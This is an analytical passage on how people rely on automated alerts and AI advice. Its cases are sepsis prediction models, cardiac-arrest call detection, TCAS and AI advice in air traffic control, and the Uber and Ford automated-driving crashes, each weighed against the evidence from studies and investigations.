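Sepsis has no test equivalent to the biopsy that follows a radiologist's suspicion of cancer, so researchers have to infer it from the patient's record. Wong, Currey and colleagues used the Sepsis-3 criteria, which require organ function to worsen around the time of a suspected infection. They counted an infection as suspected only if clinicians had ordered a culture of blood or another body fluid and given at least two doses of antibiotics.

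Under that rule, a patient whom nobody suspects of having sepsis never counts as having it. If the model flags such a patient and staff dismiss the alert, the study counts the alert as a false alarm, even if the patient had sepsis. The test therefore can't measure how well the model finds patients whom clinicians missed altogether, though an alert could help those patients most.

The time of onset is just as uncertain. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read vignettes based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8). An alert four hours before Sepsis-3 onset may therefore come three hours after clinicians would have started antibiotics.

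Treatment after an alert changes the outcome researchers use to judge the alert. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 20 of whom would develop sepsis if nobody intervened. Early antibiotics prevent sepsis in five of them, so those five look like false alarms. Another ten have failing organs for some other reason, but the alert prompts doctors to take cultures and give them antibiotics, so they meet the definition of sepsis. Researchers would report that 25% of the alerts were right, when the true figure was 20%. Without the ten extra patients, they would have reported 15%.

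Wong, Currey and colleagues looked for signs of this and found that the recorded rate of sepsis did not change noticeably after hospitals adopted the new version. That is somewhat reassuring, but the two effects could cancel out, and all four health systems had already been using alerts from the old version. A similar problem arises when a pilot responds to a collision alarm by turning away in time, but investigators can use the recorded flight paths to estimate whether the aircraft would have collided. Nobody can estimate as reliably what would have happened to a patient without antibiotics.

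### TREWS and the evidence from hospitals

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, is the best-known alternative to Epic's model. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022) reports that TREWS raised 31,591 alerts in 469,419 patient encounters over two years at five hospitals. Clinicians recorded an evaluation of 89% of the alerts and confirmed 38% of those as sepsis. By contrast, *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of Epic's alerts in 2023.

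This fits the older finding that people respond more readily to alarms that are more often right. But nurses and intensive-care doctors also helped shape TREWS, and at one hospital its developers took clinicians' advice to hold alerts until the patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction. The hospitals may also have differed in other ways, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the response was due to accuracy.

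In a prospective study of TREWS published in 2022, Adams and colleagues found fewer deaths, shorter organ failure and earlier antibiotics among patients whose alert a clinician had confirmed within three hours than among those whose alert had gone unconfirmed for longer. This was a cohort study, although the commentary calls it a trial. Clinicians may confirm an alert sooner when the case is clear or the ward is quiet, and either could affect a patient's chances. The researchers adjusted for differences between the patients, but the study is better evidence for responding promptly to an alert than for installing the system.

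Other evidence is encouraging but limited. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024) pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with alert systems (95% confidence interval 9% to 29%). *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) describes a randomised trial in Thailand in which 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour when staff had machine-learning alerts, compared with about 60% under standard care. That trial is good evidence that alerts can change what staff do, but Kamran and colleagues cite a study in which Epic's first model did not shorten the time to antibiotics.

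In April 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared Bayesian Health's version of TREWS. epocrates' *FDA clears first AI tool to flag sepsis before clinicians can* (2026) describes its purpose as flagging patients before anyone suspects sepsis. The evidence in the FDA's clearance summary (2026) doesn't establish that it does this. The study counted a flag as correct if it came within the 24 hours surrounding the onset of sepsis, so a correct flag could come after the clinicians' first order. The software's 115 inputs also include procedures, medications and requests for specialists, all of which could make the score reflect a doctor's existing suspicion.

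The device flagged 185 of 233 sepsis cases (79.4%), missing its developers' preset target that the lower end of the confidence interval exceed 80%. The FDA cleared it based on the evidence as a whole. Only 11.7% of its individual flags were correct, compared with 38% at the earlier TREWS hospitals, but the two figures come from different settings and were counted differently. In the FDA study, doctors decided who had sepsis by reviewing the records afterwards.

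An older device, the Sepsis ImmunoScore, avoids part of the problem with orders because it is only for patients whose doctor already suspects sepsis and has ordered a blood culture. It can help the doctor judge how serious the risk is but can't find patients nobody suspects of having sepsis.

### Negotiating over treatment

Advice about treating sepsis is even harder to judge than a warning about it. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to choose treatments for four real patients, three of them with AI recommendations. The recommendations came from the researchers' own copy of AI Clinician, a well-known research model. It sorts patients into 750 states and, for each state, recommends one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). It recommends the combination that, based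 on the records of 18,143 patients, is estimated to most improve long-term survival. Nobody can check an individual recommendation, because the records don't show how a patient would have fared on a different treatment.

Some clinicians ignored the advice in every case, and others always accepted at least part of it. A third group either accepted a recommendation whole or overruled it. A fourth group negotiated, following some parts of a recommendation while changing or delaying others. For example, the model recommended more vasopressor and no change in fluids for a 76-year-old woman with low blood pressure. Most of the senior doctors who considered her case without AI chose more fluid and no change in vasopressor. A clinician who negotiated might increase both.

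The usual definition of appropriate reliance is hard to apply when a clinician has followed half of the advice and nobody knows whether either half was right. Partial acceptance could also undermine the basis for the model's advice, because its developers estimated how patients would do if doctors followed its recommendations throughout, not if they combined its plan with their own.

Clinicians rated the advice 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when an explanation showed which measurements had most influenced the model's assessment of the patient. But they did not agree with its recommendations any more often. Agreement is a poor measure of reliance here, because in two of the four cases most of the senior doctors who had no AI chose the same changes to fluids and vasopressors that the model recommended.

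### Emergency calls in Copenhagen

Emergency dispatchers must judge from a caller's account whether someone's heart has stopped and, if it has, tell the caller how to give chest compressions. From September 2018 to December 2019, an AI model also analyzed calls in Copenhagen. It transcribed the speech and estimated from the words whether the patient was in cardiac arrest, but it gave dispatchers no reasons for its estimates, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) explains.

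Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, compared the model with the dispatchers on 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 concerned a confirmed cardiac arrest:

| | Dispatchers | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrests recognised | 77.5% | 85.0% |
| Other calls correctly ruled out | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| Suspected arrests that were real | 55.8% | 17.8% |

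The model recognised more arrests, and sooner, but it also raised far more false alarms. A lower alert threshold alone could explain both results, so it isn't clear that the model was better overall.

In the trial, the researchers randomly chose whether dispatchers saw the model's alerts. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of 318 cardiac arrests when they saw an alert and 90.5% of 336 when the alert was hidden. The difference was not statistically significant, and dispatchers who saw alerts were no faster.

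This is weaker evidence against the alerts than it seems. The trial included only arrests that the model had detected, and dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of those. Even if dispatchers had followed every alert, recognition could have risen by only 9.5 percentage points, but the trial was sized to detect a difference of 10. A rough confidence interval from the trial's counts runs from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 6.8, so the alerts may have done nothing or may have prevented most of the misses. The same dispatchers also handled calls with and without alerts, so anything they learned from the alerts could have improved their work on the other calls.

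Dispatchers recognised 90.5% of the arrests that the model had detected, compared with 77.5% of all arrests. The figures aren't strictly comparable because the trial left out some kinds of call, but they suggest that dispatchers and the model tended to miss the same calls. Both depended on what the caller said, just as the Spanish family doctors and their AI assistant depended on the patient's answers.

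### Whether ignoring an alert is a mistake

Blomberg and colleagues conclude that the dispatchers did not comply with the alerts and suggest more training. If dispatchers had acted on every alert, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests across both groups and sent 1,519 more full emergency responses, or about 28 for each additional arrest recognised. Urgent dispatches would have risen by 2.7%. Because a person in cardiac arrest needs help within minutes, the extra responses seem justified unless ambulances are scarce. If so, the dispatchers relied on the model too little.

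But dispatchers judge each alert separately. About 82% of the alerts shown to dispatchers were false, and a dispatcher who could hear the patient talking in the background would be right to ignore one. The trial's instructions also gave dispatchers only two choices, to ignore an alert or to immediately send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor. They might have heeded alerts more often if each one had instead prompted them to ask again whether the patient was breathing normally, which would have taken a few seconds.

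The case for ignoring alerts is stronger for Epic's first model. Alerts that came before clinicians had acted were no more informative than the base rate, and many of the others were for patients clinicians were already treating. The new version often flags sepsis hours before clinicians act, so staff who dismiss its alerts unread could lose valuable time. Kamran and colleagues mention earlier work suggesting that about 60% of alerts should be correct to justify the interruption. None of these systems is close to that level, but a single target makes little sense because some alerts call for a glance at the chart and others for antibiotics or an ambulance.

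It also matters whether people looked at an alert before they disagreed with it. TREWS users evaluated 89% of their alerts and did not confirm most of those, which is neither disuse nor complacency. A low rate of acknowledgement is harder to interpret, because some nurses may have good reason not to open an alert, such as having just left the bedside, while others may have no time or may have stopped opening alerts altogether. The University of Michigan paused Epic's alerts in April 2020, a few weeks into the COVID-19 pandemic, after nurses complained that there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021) points out that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when resources are short.

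Hospitals could learn more by asking clinicians, for a sample of patients, how likely they think sepsis is before an alert appears. If staff mostly ignored alerts about patients they had recently examined and judged to be at low risk, and were usually right, they would be using better information well. If they ignored alerts just as often about patients they had not seen for hours, they would be relying on the software too little. The Epic studies had no better measure of what doctors suspected than their orders, which give only a rough idea.

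## Conflicting instructions and AI advice in air traffic control

Airline pilots have a fixed rule for choosing between a collision-avoidance computer and an air traffic controller, whereas hospital staff usually have none for choosing between an alert and a colleague's judgement. The pilots' rule became explicit after two airliners collided near Überlingen in southern Germany on 1 July 2002, killing all 71 people on board. One crew had followed the computer and the other had followed the controller. The computer used fixed rules and was not trained on data, so the problem of conflicting advice is older than AI.

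### The Überlingen collision

BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German account of the accident, describes how the computer works. Called TCAS, it sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with their altitude. It calculates their distance from the delay in the reply, and once a second it estimates how long remains until they are closest:

time left = distance / closing speed

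At cruising height, TCAS issues a traffic advisory about 48 seconds before the predicted closest approach. This is only a prompt for the crew to look out for the other aircraft. At about 35 seconds, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to climb or descend. At Überlingen, the aircraft were 7.1 nautical miles apart at that point and closing at about 0.2 miles per second.

If both aircraft carry TCAS, the two computers coordinate so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend. The Boeing 757 was flying about 50 feet lower than the Tupolev 154, so the Boeing's crew got the instruction to descend. The difference was so small that it hardly mattered which aircraft climbed, as long as the other descended.

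| Seconds before collision | Tupolev (69 people) | Boeing (2 people) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | Controller starts to give an instruction to descend quickly | |
| 36 | TCAS: climb. The crew begins to descend | TCAS: descend. The crew does so about two seconds later |
| 29 | Controller repeats the instruction to descend | |
| 22 | | TCAS: increase descent |
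| 13 | | Crew reports a TCAS descent to the controller |
| 8 | TCAS: increase climb. The crew keeps descending | |

The Tupolev's crew noticed the conflict. The copilot pointed out that TCAS was instructing them to climb, and the instructor in command replied that the controller "is guiding us down". The pilot at the controls briefly pulled back, then pushed the nose down again after the controller repeated the instruction. The copilot, who had no official duties on that flight, brought up the conflict again eight seconds before the collision, without effect.

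The controller did not know about the TCAS instructions. He was working alone at two desks while his colleague rested, and maintenance had disabled his visual conflict alert and his direct telephone lines. When he saw the Tupolev begin to descend, he turned to a third aircraft and missed the Boeing crew's report. Watching the radar would probably not have helped him much, because it refreshed every 12 seconds and first clearly showed the Boeing's descent eight seconds before the collision.

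BFU concluded that the controller had noticed the danger too late and that the Tupolev's crew had manoeuvred against TCAS. It also blamed the confusing international rules on TCAS and the air navigation company, which had tolerated single-controller night shifts for years. The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction but also described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions. The investigators thought the instructor's decision was understandable from his point of view.

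The aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had obeyed TCAS. According to BFU, the controller's instruction would also have averted the collision if TCAS had not reacted, since the Boeing would then have stayed at its level while the Tupolev descended. Separate reliability figures for TCAS and the controller could not have revealed this danger, because the instruction to descend became wrong only because the Boeing's crew was following TCAS.

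Bayes' rule is therefore not enough for a pilot in this position, who also has to predict what the other crew will do. The BFU found that the Tupolev's crew had not allowed for the matching instruction that the Boeing would very likely receive. Bayes' rule works for a radiologist combining two opinions about a scan because the radiologist's choice doesn't change whether the patient has cancer.

TCAS could reverse its instructions if a crew did the opposite of what it advised, but only once the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The two aircraft descended at nearly the same rate and never met that condition. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, found that a software change that already existed would have triggered a reversal and separated them if the Boeing's crew had followed the new instruction.

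### Giving one source precedence

Three months after the accident, BFU recommended that pilots be required to follow TCAS whatever the controller's instructions. The European rule now requires this. The British version, CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, uses the international name for systems like TCAS. It requires pilots to follow a resolution advisory immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. During that time, the controller is not responsible for keeping the aircraft apart from other aircraft affected by the manoeuvre.

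This works because the task is narrow. TCAS has to prevent a collision within the next half minute, and it chooses only between vertical manoeuvres. It doesn't plan routes or account for delays. Its limits are known in advance. It can't detect an aircraft without a working transponder, and the system on the Tupolev would give no instructions to climb or descend when the aircraft was below about 1,000 feet, where a descent could fly it into the ground.

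Within those limits, there is good reason to think TCAS is the better source. According to safety advice to pilots reported by FlightGlobal, a controller's radar is slower and less accurate, particularly when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. The advice applies even to pilots who can see the other aircraft, because they may be looking at the wrong one. BFU goes further and argues that a pilot has no better basis for a decision than TCAS.

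The precedence applies only under those conditions. An ACAS Bulletin describes pilots who ignored controllers' instructions after receiving only a traffic advisory, or after seeing another aircraft on the TCAS display. Until TCAS issues a resolution advisory, the controller's instruction is binding. Controllers plan several minutes ahead and may already have resolved the conflict that worries the pilot. The rule gives a resolution advisory priority over a controller's instruction for a matter of seconds, and doesn't rank machines above people in general.

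Even a clear rule doesn't guarantee compliance. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, notes that some pilots ignore resolution advisories or do the opposite. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, found that crews might read some manuals as allowing them to disregard an advisory because of what they could see. In a near miss that Learmount, an aviation journalist, compares with Überlingen, the pilot of a Boeing 767 climbed on a controller's instruction although TCAS advised a descent. The pilot of an Airbus A319 obeyed TCAS and also climbed, and the aircraft passed 400 feet apart vertically and half a kilometre apart horizontally. A pilot who obeys TCAS still relies partly on the other crew to do the same.

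### Advice about separating aircraft

Researchers have also developed software that advises controllers, usually several minutes before aircraft would come too close to each other. It detects the conflict and recommends a solution, such as turning one aircraft 15 degrees to the right. The software therefore chooses an action as well as analysing information. In the older research, people struggled most after a breakdown when the automation had been choosing actions.

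In *Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control*, Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues (2016) asked whether earlier findings about conflict alerts apply to these aids. Their 24 participants controlled simulated traffic, half at medium density and half at high density. Each participant worked without advice, with reliable advice and with two kinds of unreliable advice, which differed in how much time participants had before a secondary conflict.

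The advice improved performance and reduced workload compared with working alone, even when it was unreliable, and it didn't reduce participants' awareness of the traffic. When the advice was unreliable, participants trusted it less but depended on it as much as before. Skitka's students also kept following an aid whose reliability they underestimated. With 24 people, the experiment could have missed a modest change in dependence, but it showed no sign that distrust led to disuse.

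Trapsilawati and colleagues conclude that imperfect advice helps controllers as long as its reliability stays above the level at which an aid becomes useful, which is the idea behind the 70% rule of thumb. In a follow-up, *Transparency and Conflict Resolution Automation Reliability in Air Traffic Control* (2017), Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues found benefits for professional controllers as well as novices. The older findings carried over fairly well here, probably because a simulator shows clearly whether two aircraft have come too close.

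### Many safe solutions

It is much harder to say whether a controller should have accepted a particular recommendation. In Zurich's airspace, controllers normally had to keep aircraft at the same level at least 5 nautical miles apart. Suppose two aircraft at the same level and speed are on an exact collision course, D miles apart, and one of them turns by an angle θ. Ignoring wind and the time taken to turn, the closest they will come is:

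closest distance = D × sin(θ/2)

If the two aircraft start 60 miles apart, a turn of 10 degrees keeps them at least 5.2 miles apart, 15 degrees gives 7.8 miles, and 20 degrees gives 10.4 miles. The result is the same whichever aircraft turns and whether it turns left or right. These three angles alone therefore give 12 acceptable solutions, before the controller considers changing height or speed. Other traffic may rule some out, but often several remain.

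If the software recommends a 10-degree turn and the controller chooses 20, the controller gets a wider margin but a longer route. Both solutions are safe, so it isn't useful to call rejecting the advice disuse. Accepting it doesn't show that the controller checked it, either. Unlike Skitka's simulator, which had a single correct button, this task has more than one safe answer, so researchers have to look at what happened to the aircraft, including how far apart they stayed and how much longer their routes became.

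Controllers' own habits affect which safe solution they prefer. *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) tested whether 16 professional controllers accepted advice more readily when it matched their own style. Half of the recommendations were disguised replays of the controller's own earlier solutions, and the other half were adequate but different kinds of solutions from other participants. Controllers accepted their own solutions more often and responded to them faster. *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* also found higher acceptance of matching solutions among nine trainees.

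Yet the 16 professionals rejected almost a quarter of their own solutions. They may have been prejudiced against advice they believed came from a machine, but inconsistency could also explain the rejections. Controllers don't always solve the same conflict in the same way, and *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* found that some were more consistent than others. A controller who would have chosen a different solution on a second attempt might reject a replay without any prejudice against machines. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know how often each controller repeats a solution when working alone.

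Software that copies a controller's habits will also tend to copy the controller's mistakes, a disadvantage that these acceptance rates don't measure. Its agreement with the controller is therefore weak evidence that a plan is safe. The same can be true when a radiologist and an AI model agree about an X-ray.

### A trial of machine learning

The European project MAHALO, completed in 2022, tested advice from machine learning on working controllers. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues report simulations with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, with usable data from 32. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Weeks later, the same controllers supervised an automated agent that recommended turns, which they could accept or change. Those in Sweden could also reject the recommendations.

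The recommendations came in three versions. For the first, a convolutional neural network learned the controllers' typical solutions as a group. For the second, which the researchers called optimal, a model learned by trial and error to keep aircraft apart with little detour, without using any controller's decisions. For the third, personalised version, the researchers had planned to train a network on each controller's solutions but had too little data, so they constructed the advice from patterns they found in each controller's choices. The trial therefore tested personalised advice but did not show that machine learning could produce it.

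Each site used two conflicts, and the results differed between them:

| Site and conflict | Distance targeted by "optimal" advice | Advice controllers agreed with most |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, A | 6.6 miles | Optimal |
| Italy, B | 7.7 miles | Depended on how much information they saw |
| Sweden, A | 10.7 miles | Personal and optimal |
| Sweden, B | 10.5 miles | Personal and group |

Westin and colleagues conclude that personalisation makes AI advice more acceptable. The table only partly supports this, because in the first Italian conflict controllers preferred the optimal advice to advice based on their own habits. Most controllers had varied their solutions in the first session, so six attempts at each conflict may have been too few to identify a personal style.

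The distance controllers prefer to keep between aircraft explains more. The researchers split controllers into two halves by how close their usual distance was to the one in the optimal advice. In Italy's second conflict, when the software displayed its fullest explanation, the half closer to the advice typically left the planned distance unchanged, while the other half changed it by 2.6 miles. In Sweden's second conflict, the changes were 1.1 and 3.2 miles, respectively. Each half had only seven or nine controllers, and many similar comparisons showed no significant difference, but the pattern is plausible. Much apparent distrust of a machine may be disagreement about how much distance to leave between aircraft.

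Explanations didn't raise acceptance overall. They included a diagram of the safe headings and, at the highest level, text stating the intended distance. These helped controllers see when the software's margin differed from their own, and controllers whose margins differed tended to alter the advice more. Using an explanation this way is reasonable, although a researcher who measured success by acceptance would count it as a failure.

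Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, drew up guidelines from the project. They recommend optimising solutions while allowing for each controller's preferences, and letting controllers adjust or reject advice even if this sometimes makes the result slightly worse. They also argue that machine learning is better suited to planning further ahead than to solving sudden conflicts, because its output is less predictable than that of conventional algorithms. The networks in this trial learned from at most 1,296 solutions, and a model built in 2026 might predict controllers' choices much better. It still couldn't remove the disagreement about margins, because controllers make different choices from one another and don't always repeat their own.

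### Could software overrule a controller?

The reasons for giving TCAS precedence apply only weakly to this kind of advice. At Überlingen, two crews had to act within seconds and couldn't consult each other, so they needed a single source to coordinate them. The AI advice goes to one controller who then instructs both aircraft, so the crews will still get compatible instructions if the controller prefers a different safe solution. The case for precedence would be stronger if the software planned for many aircraft at once, because changing one route could then create a conflict elsewhere that the controller hadn't foreseen.

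A high overall success rate wouldn't justify always following the software either, because it doesn't show who is right when the software and the controller disagree. Suppose they disagree about 1,000 conflicts, and both solutions are safe in 990 of them. In the other ten, only the software's solution is safe seven times, and only the controller's is safe three times. Always following the software would prevent four dangerous situations on balance. It would also override the controller 990 times with no gain in basic safety, and leave the controller monitoring plans they didn't choose. A result of seven to three could easily be chance, so even 1,000 disagreements wouldn't establish which source was better.

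Pham, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *Human-AI Hybrid Paradigm for Collaborative Air Traffic Management Systems*, propose collaboration between people and AI because air traffic management tolerates so few errors. Regulators have begun to set out what developers must show before such systems enter service. Under European guidance from 2024 on machine learning in aviation, developers should define the conditions in which a system is meant to operate. A US Federal Aviation Administration roadmap from the same year distinguishes systems that finish learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn in use. Both points matter when deciding whether an AI recommendation or the collision avoidance system TCAS should take precedence. TCAS has known limits and fixed rules, whereas tests of a system that keeps learning may not describe how it behaves a year later.

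A narrower rule seems more feasible. It could require controllers to recheck a planned instruction before sending it if the software calculates that the instruction would bring two aircraft closer than the legal minimum. The software would then have priority only on a question with a checkable answer, and controllers could still choose among the safe solutions. The rule would need an exception for emergencies, when there may be no time for a second check.

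## Supervising a car that drives itself

When software advises an air traffic controller, no aircraft turns until the controller speaks to its pilot. An automated car, by contrast, acts on its own decisions, so the driver supervising it has to notice its mistakes and intervene. Doing nothing has the same effect as agreeing, even if the driver is asleep. Researchers therefore can't measure reliance by counting accepted recommendations, so they record where drivers look and how they take over.

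Checking also has to start earlier. PRAIM's radiologists could study a mammogram after an alert appeared, whereas a driver may get no alert and has to be watching already when a hazard comes into view. How long the driver can afford to keep looking elsewhere at that moment is:

time to spare = D/v − v/(2a) − r

Suppose a hazard becomes visible 243 feet ahead of a car travelling at 45 mph. If the car can brake at 0.92 g and the driver needs 1.5 seconds to react, the driver can look up as late as about 1.1 seconds after the hazard appears and still stop in time. If the hazard appears at a random moment during a 5-second look at a phone, the driver has only about a 22% chance of looking up soon enough. At 70 mph, even a driver who was already watching the road couldn't stop in time.

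Otherwise, supervising a car is close to the classic experiments. There is one automated system, it is usually right, and the driver can check it by looking through the windscreen. Serious mistakes become obvious within seconds. But nobody can list everything that might appear on a road, and the system's reliability can change with the light, the speed or a software update.

### The crash in Tempe

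On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's records in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software, with one operator in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. Its sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian.

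| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Path it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Along the next lane and stationary, alternately |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
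| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a typical goal for that kind of object. Whenever the classification changed, it stopped using the earlier positions. Calculating a speed takes at least two positions, so after each change the software treated the woman as a new, stationary object. When a classification lasted long enough for positions to accumulate, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along it, but she was walking across. It could have predicted a crossing from her movement if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but Uber had not programmed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

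At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the woman. By 1.2 seconds, that was no longer possible, and it detected an emergency. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do, so that it could verify the hazard or the operator could take over. It did not alert the operator during that second. Uber had introduced the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. Uber also did not allow the software to brake hard merely to make an unavoidable collision less severe. The software sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

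The operator had been streaming a video on her phone for the whole trip. She looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her last look down began 6 seconds before impact and lasted 5 seconds. She began to steer away 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman.

### What perception and complacency each explain

The car's perception software had to sort whatever the sensors detected into a few categories. The car needed its operator to intervene because the software could not settle on a category for a woman walking beside a bicycle. The car stayed in its lane at a steady speed while the classification kept changing, so an operator could not have seen the problem by watching how the car drove.

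Other faults, such as discarding an object's past positions and waiting a second before braking, came from ordinary design choices that a hand-written program could also have included. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving, partly to avoid interference between the two sets of radar. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulations assumed perfect sensors.

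None of this explains why the operator didn't brake, since she needed only to see the woman, not to know how the software had classified her. The car came out of a curve 243 feet before the point of impact, and the NTSB calculated that an attentive operator could have stopped in time by braking hard within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve. This estimate is cautious; the formula above allows about 2.6 seconds, including the time to react.

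Earlier in the trip, the operator had taken over within 3 seconds of an alert that the system was disengaging. She later missed a hazard for which no alarm sounded, an omission error like those in Skitka's simulator. The conditions also favoured complacency. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's test cars had travelled it about 50,000 times.

The NTSB calls her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. I think that is probably right, but one crash has no comparison group. Someone who streams a video in an automated car might also do it in an ordinary one, and starting a video is a more deliberate choice than neglecting a gauge while busy with a joystick.

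The NTSB also criticises Uber for replacing its two-person crews with single operators about five months before the crash. Skitka's experiment with pairs gives some reason to doubt that a second person would have helped. However, her co-pilots had arithmetic to do, whereas Uber had assigned one operator to watch the road and the other to take notes. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator and installed a camera that sends an alert when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds.

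### What drivers do when the car steers

Field studies can compare how people drive with and without automation, which a single crash can't show. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, has followed volunteers through four-week trials of cars with partial automation, which steer and control their speed but need the driver's constant supervision. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier trial with a Volvo S90. Later in that trial, drivers were more likely to be looking at or handling something unrelated to driving when the car was steering than when they drove manually. Drivers may switch the system on when the road is easy, so automation might not explain the whole difference.

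The newer results are more worrying. According to the summary in NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), later systems, which steer for longer without interruption, led to considerably more of these activities than earlier systems from the same manufacturer. The flight-simulator experiments would predict this, since people watch a system less carefully when it seldom needs them. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) found a related change in a simulator, where drivers looked at the speedometer less often while the automation was driving.

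Reminders to pay attention help only up to a point. In another field study that NTSB cites, drivers using systems that required hands on the wheel got a first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that as drivers learned how the reminders worked, they became more likely to look away or let go of the wheel completely while an alert was on or within 10 seconds of one. The longer they used the system, the sooner they let go again once an alert stopped. Knowing how the reminders work does not tell a driver when the car is likely to fail.

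A less polished system may keep drivers more involved. Some cars let the driver steer a little without switching the automation off. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) found that people used to such cars were more willing to steer or put their hands on the wheel in awkward situations. NTSB describes research in which shared steering made a car less precise at staying in the centre of its lane but kept drivers more engaged. Feeling the imperfection reminded drivers that the car needed their help. The benefit applies only to systems that require hands on the wheel.

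### Two crashes with hands-free driving

In February and March 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary cars in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people. Both drivers were using BlueCruise, which lets people take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways as long as they watch the road. The Mach-Es were travelling at 75 and 72 mph, and neither the drivers nor the automation braked.

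This was partly because of how Ford designed the system. Above 65 mph, its cruise control does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving. Ford worried that the system would mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars and brake without cause. A separate emergency braking system was on in both cars, but Ford told the NTSB that it wouldn't expect such systems to reach the confidence needed to act in conditions like these. The owner's manual did not specifically mention the cruise control's limit.

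Drivers probably would not have learned it from experience either. Suppose an automated car makes serious mistakes at random, on average once every 50,000 miles, and the driver has to correct them. After 12,000 miles, a driver has a 79% chance of never having seen one. The driver gets plenty of feedback, but nearly all of it is reassuring. The NTSB did not consider unfamiliarity with the system a factor for either driver, but it points out that continued use can teach people to trust a system in situations that seem easy.

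Ford's cars also had a camera to check that drivers were watching the road. The system warned drivers after they had looked away for 5 seconds, but a 0.2-second glance at the road reset the timer. A driver could therefore look away for 4.8 seconds at a time, or 96% of the time, without a warning. At 75 mph, a car travels about 530 feet in 4.8 seconds.

During the last 5 seconds, the driver in San Antonio looked mostly at the navigation screen and at the road for a total of only 1 second. The system classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. Over the last 30 seconds, he had looked away for between 14 and 20 seconds. Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, now expects a warning once a driver has looked away for a total of 10 seconds in any 30, and only a 2-second look at the road resets the count.

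The Philadelphia driver was drunk, and the camera recorded her as looking ahead. She was probably looking at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators recreated this position in another Mach-E, the system recorded looking at the phone as looking at the road. NTSB also cites research showing that drivers may see a hazard and expect the car to deal with it, so even real glances at the road can be misleading.

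Ford responded that NTSB had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise (Skores, 2026, *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). That doesn't answer NTSB's main criticism of what Ford designed the system to do.

### Telling drivers how certain the car is

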